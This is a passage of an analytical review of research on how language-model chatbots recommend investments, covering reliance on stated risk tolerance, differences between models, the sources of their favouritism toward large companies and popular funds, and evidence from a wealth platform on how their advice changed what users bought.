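The surrogate was usually a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts clients with a series of questions, such as whether the client is aggressive. Ross and Lo fitted the surrogate on four fifths of the clients at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the surrogate does no better than guessing the average for everyone.

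Each question in a tree reduces the prediction error by some amount, and the method credits that reduction to the fact that the question used. The credits, divided by their total, give every fact a share *s* of the predictive weight. The concentration of these shares has the same form as an HHI:

$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

An FC near 1 means that a single fact has nearly all the weight. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, R² was 0.88 and FC was 0.78. Risk tolerance alone had 88 percent of the weight, and 0.88 squared is about 0.78, so all the other facts together added almost nothing to FC. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, and in an earlier version of the work they wrote that the models "act as decision trees".

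| Model | Shares | Bonds | Cash and savings | Tax-advantaged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk tolerance, 88% | Risk tolerance, 74% | Risk tolerance, 82% | Education goal, 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Risk tolerance, 69% | Risk tolerance, 58% | Risk tolerance, 37% | Education goal, 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Risk tolerance, 54% | Risk tolerance, 39% | Risk tolerance, 23% | Education goal, 70% |
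| GPT-5.4 | Risk tolerance, 55% | Risk tolerance, 52% | Liquid assets, 30% | Education goal, 73% |

The table gives the most important fact for each decision when the models had no web search. Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, but their detailed results put the lowest figure for shares at 53.5 percent. Relying on an education goal is harmless, since the menu's college savings plan is of little use to clients without one. The GPT-5.4 models used a wider range of facts than GPT-4o, especially for cash.

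These percentages depend on the clients in the sample. A fact that completely changes the right answer for a few people can still carry little weight overall. For example, the shortest timeline was one to five years, so the study hardly tests whether a model would protect someone who needs the money within a year.

### What web search changed

Web search lowered the HHI for all four models, though only by 0.01 for GPT-5.4. It also made different clients' portfolios more alike for the three GPT-5.4 models, so that two clients had around 60 percent of their money in common. It did not change how similar GPT-4o's portfolios were.

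The instructions may have caused much of this. The model never used the search tool when Ross and Lo only offered it, and used it for 0.7 percent of clients when they encouraged it. They then required searches for current interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. None of these depends on the client, so the searches added much the same information to every request. A chatbot that searched for the tax rules on a particular client's pension might produce more personal advice.

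Search also made the models rely less on risk tolerance in some decisions. Feature concentration fell by 65 percent for GPT-4o's cash allocations. Ross and Lo report a 16 percent rise for shares, but this looks like a sign error. In their appendix, the weight of risk tolerance falls from 88 to 81 percent, which implies that concentration fell by roughly 16 percent.

The models also tended to use round numbers. Without search, between 89 and 100 percent of all allocations were multiples of five. Rounding can erase small differences between clients, because someone who should have 18 percent in bonds and someone who should have 22 both get 20. But it doesn't explain the effect of search, because the GPT-5.4 models used fewer round numbers with search and their portfolios still became more alike.

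Clients would struggle to tell from the explanations that search had made their portfolios less personal. Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the explanations that each tested model wrote with and without search for 100 clients. For GPT-5.4, the judges rated the explanation with search more relevant to the client in 37 percent of cases and equally relevant in 60 percent.

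### Is it wrong to rely on risk tolerance?

In the simplest textbook model of portfolio choice, a client's best share of stocks is

$$\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

where μ − *r* is the return that stocks should earn above cash, σ is their volatility and γ is the client's aversion to risk. With an extra return of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, a client with a γ of 2 should hold 62.5 percent in stocks, and one with a γ of 5 should hold 25 percent. Age, income and timeline don't appear in the formula at all. By this standard, a model that looks mainly at risk tolerance is doing the right thing, and Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues regard the pattern as broadly appropriate.

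Ross and Lo object that suitability also depends on a client's capacity for risk. Someone may love taking risks but have no savings to fall back on. The textbook formula leaves out things like future wages, which are a good reason for a young person with a steady job to hold more shares than a retired person with the same attitude to risk. A client's answer to one question is also a poor measure of γ.

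*Same Person, Different Advice* shows how much that last problem matters. The researchers used 800 real American households from a national survey that asked the same people about their risk tolerance in 2007 and 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41 percent of the full survey sample chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave each household's profile twice to seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and changed only the risk-tolerance answer.

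For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Someone with 100,000 dollars could be told to move about 30,000 dollars because they chose a neighbouring answer. Some of those people had really changed their minds, since the financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But in a separate group who answered only six months apart, with no crisis in between, the recommended share still changed by 11 to 18 points on average, even counting people whose answer stayed the same.

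Real households' stock holdings vary much less with risk tolerance. Among households with similar finances, one step on the four-point scale went with a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of stocks, compared with 20 to 29 in the models' advice. This doesn't prove that the models overreact, because many households rarely adjust their investments. But the same study cites other research in which a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' did.

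When clients rated their willingness to take risks at 10 out of 10, the newer models also took age into account, recommending about 85 percent in stocks to those under 40 and 55 percent to those aged 60 or over. GPT-5.2 also recommended fewer stocks to older people when Choukhmane and colleagues gave it questions written by ordinary people. At the other end of the scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 test clients, whatever their age or wealth, which is hard to defend for a cautious 30-year-old saving for retirement.

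*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from Bond University in Australia, had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose among three portfolios with 30, 60 or 90 percent in shares for 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon influenced all three models' choices most. Taking the horizon into account may have been easier than in Ross and Lo's test, because each client had only nine characteristics and the models had only three options. Heuristic collapse is therefore best understood as heavy reliance on one answer, and its severity varies by model and task.

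### The same household, different chatbots

If a user says little about themselves, the model has to assume some attitude to risk. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, tried to measure that default with the questionnaire test described earlier. They told three models to imagine being an individual investor and gave them seven questions from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o was classed as moderately aggressive, with an average risk score of 24.7. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 were classed as moderate, with scores of 20.0 and 19.7.

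When Cho and colleagues described the investor only as having below-average wealth, the average scores fell to between 7 and 13. For above-average wealth, they rose to around 30. So the models do respond to wealth when they are given no other information about the investor. When a full profile includes a stated risk tolerance, they seem to rely on that instead.

These defaults are a weak guide to actual advice. GPT-4o was the most aggressive of the three models in the questionnaire but favoured savings in the audit's portfolios. The models are also old, and answering a questionnaire as an investor is a different task from advising one.

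The Bond University comparison is more useful, because it gave each model the same clients and tested much newer models. ChatGPT and Gemini chose the same portfolio for 94 percent of clients, but all three models agreed on only 73 percent. When the models disagreed, Claude was usually the exception. It chose the most cautious portfolio for 28 percent of clients, while the other two did so for about half. Variation between repeated answers doesn't explain the gap, since each model gave the same answer all five times for at least 83 percent of clients.

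The models also differed in how much risk they recommended for some goals. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended safer portfolios for a child's education than for retirement, while Claude recommended riskier ones. For a 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, an income of 300,000 dollars and 30 years until retirement, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest portfolio was 4 percent with ChatGPT, 17 percent with Claude and 37 percent with Gemini. The researchers chose this client because the decision was close, so most clients would see smaller differences between models.

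*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia test of seven chatbots on a few household finance questions. One client was 30, earned 100,000 dollars and had an unemployed spouse and two children. Claude recommended 37,500 dollars in emergency savings for this client, about 10,000 more than the other chatbots on average. When asked how much a retired couple could withdraw from their savings each year, all seven gave the traditional answer of 4 percent. Chatbots probably agree most where a well-known rule of thumb exists.

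The Georgia researchers also varied the client's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, and Meta AI suggested fewer stocks for women. These results come from very few invented households, so they can't show how common such differences are. In the larger Bond University test, gender had no detectable effect on ChatGPT's or Gemini's recommendations, but Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios than otherwise identical men.

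The choice of chatbot may affect portfolio advice more than the client's country does. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice varied more between models than between countries. The explanations mentioned local conditions, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries, another case of a standard portfolio with a personal-sounding explanation.

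In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 190 professional advisers and nine models recommended portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals. The researchers estimate that this caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years while doing little to reduce long-term volatility, though the advisers' fees would consume much of the difference.

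That result is compatible with the finding by Winder and colleagues that chatbots take too much risk, because the two studies examine different parts of the portfolio. A chatbot can recommend too few shares overall and still concentrate them too heavily in American technology companies. The client then gives up some of the expected return from shares without getting the protection of a broader fund.

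In a similar experiment, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that human advisers were also biased. Their recommendations strongly reflected their own portfolios, though less so among older and more experienced advisers. Because advisers' own portfolios differ, their biases partly cancel out across many clients, whereas millions of people who consult the same model all get the same bias.

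## Experiments on why the same names come up

There are four likely reasons why a model keeps recommending Apple or Vanguard. The name may be very common in the text the model learned from, or that text may be unusually favourable to the company. The developer may have tuned the model towards answers that sound safe. Or the model may search the web and repeat what popular pages recommend.

These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together in famous companies. To isolate one, a researcher has to change it and keep the others fixed.

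| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the name appears in the training text | What the text says about the company |
| Tone | Whether the training text is favourable | The number of mentions |
| Tuning | What the developer rewards after the initial training | The initial training |
| Web search | Whether the model can search, and which pages it finds | The model and the question |

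The frequency experiment would be very expensive because it requires training a large model several times on edited text. Outsiders usually can't even count the mentions, because most developers keep their training data secret. So researchers mostly use substitutes, such as hiding a company's name.

### Hiding the name

The most direct evidence on frequency comes from OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often names appear in that text with language models' judgments of their popularity. The judgments matched the counts more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially for larger models. So models pick up how much text exists about something, but a model that judges a company popular won't necessarily recommend its shares.

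Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, compared models' scores for the same financial text with and without the company's name. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) ran a similar comparison on stock picks. A model chose the 20 best value investments from about 500 companies in the S&P 500, using figures on valuation, growth, quality and payouts to shareholders. When the prompt also included the tickers, an average of 7 of the 20 picks changed.

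Some of that 35 percent is probably due to chance, but when four OpenAI models repeated an identical ranking of Chinese companies, only 5 to 17 percent of the picks changed. Two health insurers, Elevance and Cigna, were among the stocks that moved up in four of five runs, so the names didn't help only the most famous companies.

When products are otherwise identical, a familiar name can determine which one a model recommends. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with the same specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. This choice is easy to defend, since a brand with no record anywhere may not exist.

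Names mattered much less in the one such test with assets other than stocks. Wu gave nine models a list of attributes, such as government backing or a fixed supply, for Bitcoin, Treasury bills and six other assets, and asked which assets were most reliable as money. Replacing the names with labels like "Instrument 1" moved Bitcoin by at most one place in the ranking. Giving Bitcoin the attributes of a Treasury bill raised it by up to two places, and an invented asset called "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's attributes ranked about where Bitcoin did. But people who ask a chatbot where to invest don't supply a list of attributes, so the name could matter more.

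### Balanced evidence about 427 stocks

Another way to detect a model's bias is to give it equally strong arguments on both sides and see which side it chooses. Lee and colleagues did this in *Your AI, Not Your View* with 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent four reasons to buy each stock and four to sell it, each with a predicted price change of exactly 5 percent.

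Six other models then saw equal numbers of reasons for and against a stock and had to answer "buy" or "sell". The researchers asked ten times per stock, shuffled the reasons each time, and calculated

$$\pi = \frac{|\text{buy answers} - \text{sell answers}|}{10}$$

A score of 1 means the model gave the same answer all ten times. The table shows the average scores by company size and the sectors with the highest and lowest scores.

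| Model | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter | Highest sector | Lowest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 | Energy, 0.96 | Consumer defensive, 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | Technology, 0.84 | Basic materials, 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 | Utilities, 0.65 | Consumer cyclical, 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 | Energy, 0.54 | Basic materials, 0.33 |
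| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Energy, 0.48 | Communication services, 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 | Basic materials, 0.47 | Communication services, 0.32 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. Their score doesn't show this, because it ignores the direction of the answers. A model that said "sell" ten times out of ten about Apple would get the same score as one that said "buy" ten times. What the table shows is that some models are more decided about large companies, which fits the researchers' explanation that the training text contains more about them. (A follow-up, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), uses a signed version of the score that separates buying from selling.)

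The lower scores are also closer to chance than they look. A model that tossed a coin each time would average about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly. GPT-4.1's scores of around 0.4 mean that it gave its more common answer about seven times in ten, compared with just over six for the coin.

The sector results are the weakest part. The researchers compared each model's highest sector with its lowest, but with eleven sectors, a sizeable gap will often appear by chance. Only Llama's gap is clearly large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for this. No one sector ranked highest for every model, and technology ranked highest only for DeepSeek, so this experiment can't explain why chatbots' portfolios contain so many technology stocks.

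The next step tested how well the models' leanings held up against opposing reasons. When every reason in the prompt opposed a model's earlier answer, all six models nearly always switched. They switched much less often when the prompt included even one or two reasons supporting that answer, although the opposing reasons were always in the majority. In one published example, the prompt gave one reason to buy the oil services company Halliburton and two to sell it, each worth 5 percent, and the model still chose to buy. The models with the strongest leanings switched least often.

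A model that kept its view despite the reasons it was given was not always wrong, since those reasons were fictional and there may have been good grounds to discount them. But a service that gives a model fresh news needs it to respond to that news. Lee and colleagues also warn that the method is poorly suited to reasoning models, because a model that works through the problem before answering can add up the percentages.

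A separate test gave models one reason to follow a stock's recent price trend and another to bet against it. All six models tended to bet against the trend, four of them significantly so in statistical terms. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency when models forecast from past returns. They expected trends to continue more than they really do. The daily stock picks also leaned towards recent winners. Price history can thus push a model towards or against a trend, depending partly on whether it is presented as an argument or as numbers.

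### Reading confidence from token probabilities

*Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen models on about 150 US companies without giving them any evidence. The models had to choose which of two companies was the better investment and could answer only with a ticker. Each pair appeared in both orders, with three repetitions.

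They measured how strongly a model preferred one ticker rather than just recording its choice. Multiplying the probabilities of a ticker's tokens (the words or pieces of words in which a model writes) gives the probability of the whole ticker, and the model's confidence in company A over company B is

$$\text{confidence in A} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose NVDA consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, so the ticker has a probability of 0.54. If the rival ticker has a probability of 0.18, the confidence in Nvidia is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18), or 75 percent. This figure describes how the model would answer, not the chance that Nvidia is the better investment, and the answer may reflect only familiarity.

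The researchers averaged these figures for each company and compared them with its financial data. Confidence rose with market value in all four models. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.50, so market value accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in confidence between companies. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation fell to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant when the calculation used ranks instead of dollar values, so the link in that model probably depends on a few very large companies.

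Dimino and colleagues write that both size and valuation raise confidence, but the two are nearly the same here. The valuation figures that mattered were market value and enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash. Measures of whether a stock is cheap, such as the price-to-book ratio, were not among the strongest predictors. The other strong predictors, free cash flow and two counts of a company's shares, also tend to be higher for bigger companies.

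A company's industry appeared to explain 52 to 67 percent of the variation in confidence. But judging by the published test statistics, random groups of the same sizes would have explained about 40 percent, because the study divided a small number of companies among 27 industries.

The result closest to product bias came when the researchers also asked which company was better for growth, dividends, risk and six other criteria. The models' confidence in a given company stayed fairly stable across these questions, although the best company for dividends is often a poor choice for growth. Their confidence in technology companies changed the most.

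Dimino and colleagues present their correlations as descriptive rather than causal. Large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides fame, and a model could favor them because of their cash flow, their stability or the amount of text about them.

### Tone and missing news

CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) argues that the bias stems from how much text there is about each stock. Its author, the finance PhD student Toghrul Aghbabali, names four channels that create more text about some stocks than others: company size, sector, trading volume, and attention on social media and in searches. He expects models to give more optimistic assessments of stocks with more text and more cautious assessments of neglected ones. The article is an opinion piece based on other people's research, and its four channels overlap so much that they are hard to test separately.

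An experiment with Chinese companies suggests that less coverage can also make a model more optimistic. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked the American ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 to predict share prices six months ahead for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. ChatGPT's predictions were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5 percent of the average actual price, and its errors were 12.3 percent larger.

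The likely reason is that ChatGPT had missed bad news. The average company had 27 articles in the Chinese media sample and fewer than two in the American one, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. Where the missing articles were mostly favourable, ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek. When the researchers put summaries of the Chinese news into both models' prompts, the gap disappeared, almost entirely because ChatGPT's answers changed.

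The researchers also tested other explanations. The two models made similar predictions for 5,844 American companies, which were presumably well covered in both models' training data. Their predictions were also similar for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to be biased towards such names in general. This is good evidence that missing information can cause a bias, and that the direction depends on what is missing. But a high price forecast doesn't mean that ChatGPT would recommend the stock. If the American press has published only two articles about a company, ChatGPT may never name it when asked for five good stocks, however high a price it would forecast if asked about that company.

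Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested tone more directly by training GPT-4o mini on invented financial news. One copy of the model was trained on 5,287 positive stories and another on 4,713 negative ones. Each copy then chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The copy trained on positive news chose the stock 59 percent of the time, and the copy trained on negative news chose it 34 percent of the time. Even restaurant reviews had an effect, with the stock chosen 51 percent of the time after positive reviews and 42 percent after negative ones.

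These results show that favourable text can make a model take more risk even when the text is unrelated to the investment. They don't show that favourable text about Apple makes a model prefer Apple to Microsoft. Testing that would require training a model on stories about particular companies.

In Zheng's main experiment, eight GPT models chose between a stock and a bond. Before each choice, they received a picture, such as a happy investor or a crying athlete, and described what it brought to mind. Their instructions said that the picture was irrelevant. The stock was either good, with a 75 percent chance of paying 10 dollars, or bad, with a 25 percent chance. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's only when *p* is above 0.8.

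The models chose the stock about 17 percentage points more often with the most positive pictures than with the most negative ones. Their stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed, and on average it was close to the mathematically correct answer. They chose the stock 46 percent of the time, far more often than their own probabilities justified. The pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models less than they affected older models.

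The order of the questions matters, though. The models normally gave their probability after choosing and seeing the payoff. When Zheng asked for it right after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on the probability too. A model's assessment of an investment can be a poor guide to what it will recommend, so researchers studying product bias need to test the recommendations directly.

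CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) reports that nine OpenAI models evaluated identical financial facts differently depending on whether the prompt framed them positively or negatively. The effect was most consistent for falls in a portfolio's value and for client retention.

### How tuning changes the favourite

Models often recommend a brand other than the best-known one, so frequency does not fully explain their recommendations. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one, and then to say which they would pick. The most common answer changed between naming and picking in 26 categories, including from Chase to Ally for banks and from Nike to Brooks for running shoes.

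To find out when this happens, Parikh used three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The models already linked the recommended brand with advice after their initial training on a huge body of text. The next stage, which teaches a model to answer questions, changed the choice little. Direct preference optimisation, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to produce the kind marked as better, had a much larger effect. It raised the probability of the recommended brand over the best-known one by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models.

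The training pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. Of 260,000 pairs for one family of models, only three had a better answer that named the brand the models later favoured, so the models must have learned a more general preference that also affects which brands they recommend. For one of the three models, GPT-4o had judged which answers were better, and training on those judgements moved the model 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. If developers use similar models as judges, this could help explain why competing chatbots recommend the same brands.

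Tuning for caution doesn't seem to explain this, since it should favour the market leader. Other evidence also suggests that tuning's effect depends on the developer. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared models' probability judgments before and after tuning and found that tuning reduced bias in the Qwen models but made the Llama models more optimistic. Specialising a model in finance doesn't seem to remove bias either. Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested 23 models in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* and found more pronounced biases in those built for finance.

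### Web search

Popular web pages can influence an answer only if the model looks at them. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but didn't for any of the 42 categories. It still moved away from the best-known brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the main test found a change, and it kept the same brand as the other models in 14 of the remaining 16. Ross and Lo's portfolio models also didn't use the search tool until the instructions required it. Search therefore can't be the main reason for the repeated names, at least in tests like these.

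Search can still change the answer when a model uses it. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 questions about five industries, including financial technology, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without search and to Perplexity, which always searches. GPT and Gemini agreed with each other on the leading brand more often than either did with Perplexity. But Perplexity also uses a different model, so search may not explain the difference.

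Cao and colleagues turned on search without changing the models, and the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's price predictions for Chinese companies shrank by 78 percent. Search can therefore correct a bias as well as create one. Supplying the relevant news directly worked better, probably because a search also returns many irrelevant pages.

### Are large companies simply better answers?

An unbiased model that recommended stocks in proportion to their market weights would still name Apple far more often than a small company. Large companies are also less likely to fail, and there is more reliable information about them. A careful adviser might reasonably stick to companies it can describe accurately. Cao and colleagues found larger errors for companies with little American coverage, which supports this approach. When Dimino and colleagues asked the Qwen models about risk, the two larger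 models sensibly had less confidence in companies whose shares moved more with the market.

This probably justifies part of the preference, but not its size in the audit, where GPT-4o gave Apple and Microsoft about four times their market weight. It also doesn't justify naming Apple to someone who asked for small companies. Better information makes a forecast more accurate, but it doesn't make the stock a better buy, because other investors have the same information and the price already reflects it.

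Market weights don't imply that a larger company is a better investment, so they can't justify choosing the larger of two named stocks. The preference for larger companies in the Qwen tests needs another justification, such as lower risk.

### From forced choices to open questions

Most of these experiments put the company's name in the prompt, but someone who asks "Where should I invest?" supplies no names. The model has to come up with candidates before choosing among them, and a test that offers two tickers covers only the choice.

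The two steps can give different results. In Parikh's test, the brand a model named first when simply asked for one was on its list of recommendations 83 percent of the time but was its final pick only 31 percent of the time. Frequency probably matters most for getting on the list, and tuning for the choice that follows. The nightly scores for the Russell 1000 fit this too, because that test did not require coming up with company names, and the scores were only weakly related to company size.

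If so, the forced-choice experiments miss the step where fame helps most. Their results make it plausible that models favour large companies for reasons unrelated to the client, but they don't show how much of Qwen-Plus's 31.57 percent for Apple comes from frequency, tone or tuning. The largest test also used only S&P 500 companies, so even its "smallest" quarter contained no really small ones.

There is very little experimental evidence on other products. Wu asked about Bitcoin as money, and Parikh asked one question about banks and one about credit cards. None of these experiments tested fund companies, although in the audit's most extreme result, Gemini put 90 percent of fund money into Vanguard. Vanguard is both the largest mutual fund company in the United States and a favourite of people who care about low fees, so frequent mentions, favourable text and a preference for good value learned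 in tuning would all lead to the same answer.

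## What real users ask, are told and then buy

Experiments with invented clients and forced choices leave out what people actually type and whether they act on the answer. Both are hard to observe together, because the chatbot company has the conversations and a bank or broker has the trades. Baldinger, a doctoral student in finance at New York University, obtained data that contain both. They come from Mezzi, an American wealth management platform where people link the investment accounts they hold elsewhere, and which added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. (She worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it.)

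The assistant's effect wasn't obvious beforehand. Sound advice could lead people to diversify, but the assistant could also encourage more stock picking by making individual companies easier to research. Or it could agree with whatever the user already planned.

### Index funds that few people asked for

In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026) describes the data as 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers linked to several years of each investor's trades and holdings. Gupta supervised the research, so his account is well informed but not independent.

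Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 percent of prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 percent of answers, so it did more than agree with its users. When the user didn't mention a stock or ticker, about 90 percent of the assistant's buy recommendations were for an ETF or mutual fund. The pattern held across topics and models, and when the same investor asked different questions.

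Most answers contained no fund recommendation, probably because most questions didn't call for one. Users also asked about taxes, retirement, risk and the performance of what they already owned.

The recommendations were very concentrated by product. VTI, Vanguard's total US stock market fund, received 54 percent of them but holds only 16 percent of the assets in its category. That is more than three times its neutral share, not far below the ratio for Apple and Microsoft in GPT-4o's answers to the seven-model audit. With 54 percent going to one fund, the HHI must be at least 0.29, so the recommendations were at least as concentrated as if they had been split equally among three or four products.

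### Did the advice change what people bought?

Investors started using the assistant in different months, so Baldinger could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group starts in March and another in September. Between February and April, index funds go from 30 to 42 percent of the first group's purchases and from 30 to 34 percent of the second group's. The second group hasn't started yet, so its rise of 4 points must have another cause, such as a fall in the stock market. Subtracting those 4 points from the first group's 12 leaves an estimated effect of 8 points. The final estimate combines comparisons like this one across the starting months.

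Baldinger estimates that investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. Gupta puts this at about 23 percent of the level before adoption, which implies that index funds rose from roughly 33 to 41 percent of new purchases. That is a big change by the standards of financial education, but most of the money still went into other investments. The rise appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. Fund fees also fell, and volatility that comes from individual companies rather than the market fell by 11 to 14 percent.

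The design works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant. Their purchasing trends did not diverge before adoption, which is reassuring. But some people may decide to sort out their finances and then, in the same week, open the assistant and buy an index fund. An immediate jump in purchases is about as consistent with this explanation as with the assistant persuading people to buy.

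Mezzi provided a second test. In December 2025 it rewrote the assistant's system prompt to encourage recommendations of specific tickers, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying a ticker rose from 18 to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instruction and fell by the same amount afterwards. Users had no say in the prompt changes, so a sudden interest in diversification can't explain the pattern. Many Americans rearrange their investments around the end of the tax year, however, and that could produce a similar rise and fall. Still, the two tests have different weaknesses and produced almost the same result, so the advice probably changed what people bought.

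When an answer recommended buying a product, users bought it within ten trading days 36 percent of the time. Some of them would have bought it anyway, so this figure doesn't measure persuasion.

### What 43 basis points means

Baldinger measures the benefit as a reduction in return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up through poor diversification at a given level of risk. In its usual form,

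$$\text{return loss} = S_b\,\sigma_p - \mu_p$$

where σ is the volatility of the investor's portfolio, μ is its expected return above cash, and *S* is the expected return above cash that a well-diversified benchmark earns for each point of volatility.

Suppose the benchmark earns 5 points above cash with a volatility of 15 percent. A client has half her money in cash and half in a few stocks, which gives her a volatility of 12 percent and an expected return 3 points above cash. Putting 80 percent in the benchmark and 20 percent in cash would give her the same volatility and an expected return 4 points above cash. Her return loss is 1 percentage point (100 basis points), or 100 dollars a year on a portfolio of 10,000 dollars.

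On Mezzi, return loss fell by an average of 43 basis points after adoption, and by 101 for investors with less diversified portfolios. Over 30 years, 10,000 dollars would grow to about 5,600 dollars more at 5.43 percent a year than at 5 percent. However, the 43 basis points are calculated from what people held, and nobody has earned them yet. Return loss, as usually calculated, also ignores taxes, which matter to someone who sells a stock at a large profit to diversify.

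### How far one platform generalises

People who link all their accounts to a wealth platform probably care more about their investments than most people do. They also already had investments, and about two thirds of their new purchases were something other than index funds, so their choices had plenty of room to improve. The results are weak evidence about people who keep all their savings in a bank.

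Mezzi also gave the assistant each user's holdings, which general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have only if the user provides them. Gupta reports that users were more likely to follow answers that referred to those holdings. Other personal details, such as the user's preferences, had no detectable effect. ChatGPT's recommendations may well resemble the assistant's, since the underlying models are the same, but they would probably change fewer people's purchases.

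Users' purchases changed about as much after one edit to Mezzi's system prompt as they did after the assistant was introduced, so a platform with different instructions could get quite different results.

### Advice for a representative sample

Choukhmane and colleagues studied questions from ordinary people rather than from investors on one platform. They recruited 1,000 American adults online and kept 952 after checking that they had written their own prompts and included enough detail. The sample broadly matched the population in age, gender and income, though it had too many unemployed people and too few over 70 or on the lowest incomes.

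Each participant wrote three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The instruction for the third prompt matters for product bias because it invited questions about proportions rather than about which company's shares to buy.

In one published example, a 23-year-old who earned $30,000 a year wanted "preferably slow gain". GPT-5.2 first suggested saving three to six months of expenses in a high-yield savings account, paying off credit cards and claiming any matching contribution from an employer. It then suggested a total-market index fund or a target-date fund. It mentioned Fidelity, Vanguard and Schwab only as places to open a retirement account.

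The advice often covered things that people hadn't asked about. About 6 percent of participants mentioned emergency savings or similar needs for ready cash, but 83 percent of answers did. Bonds appeared in 10 percent of prompts and 54 percent of answers. Individual stocks also came up more often in answers (11 percent) than in prompts (1.5 percent), but they were a minor topic in both.

The researchers simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89 to find out how following such advice would affect people's finances over time. Every year, each simulated person was given a prompt from a real participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit. GPT-5.2 answered, a smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulation then added random pay changes, job losses and investment returns.

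More than 99 percent of the simulated people owned shares at some point. On average, they held about 65 percent of their savings in stocks, nearly all of it in diversified funds, and that percentage fell after age 45. By retirement, about 40 percent also held individual stocks and 75 percent held other risky assets such as gold or cryptocurrency, but holders had only 2 to 3 percent of their wealth in each category. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. In real life, a third of the participants owned no shares.

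The advice was weaker on existing holdings. When rising share prices increased someone's proportion of stocks, the model almost never recommended moving it back, even though real households undo about half of such changes. This is probably because the answers mostly concern new savings. Someone with a large holding in one company could therefore follow the advice for years and remain badly exposed to that company. On Mezzi, where the model could see people's holdings, the least diversified investors improved the most.

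The main limitation is that the simulation assumes people follow the advice. Baldinger's data suggest that many do, at least on her platform. Participants also wrote single prompts and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

#### Differences between the people who asked

The researchers also ran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time and kept the random events the same.

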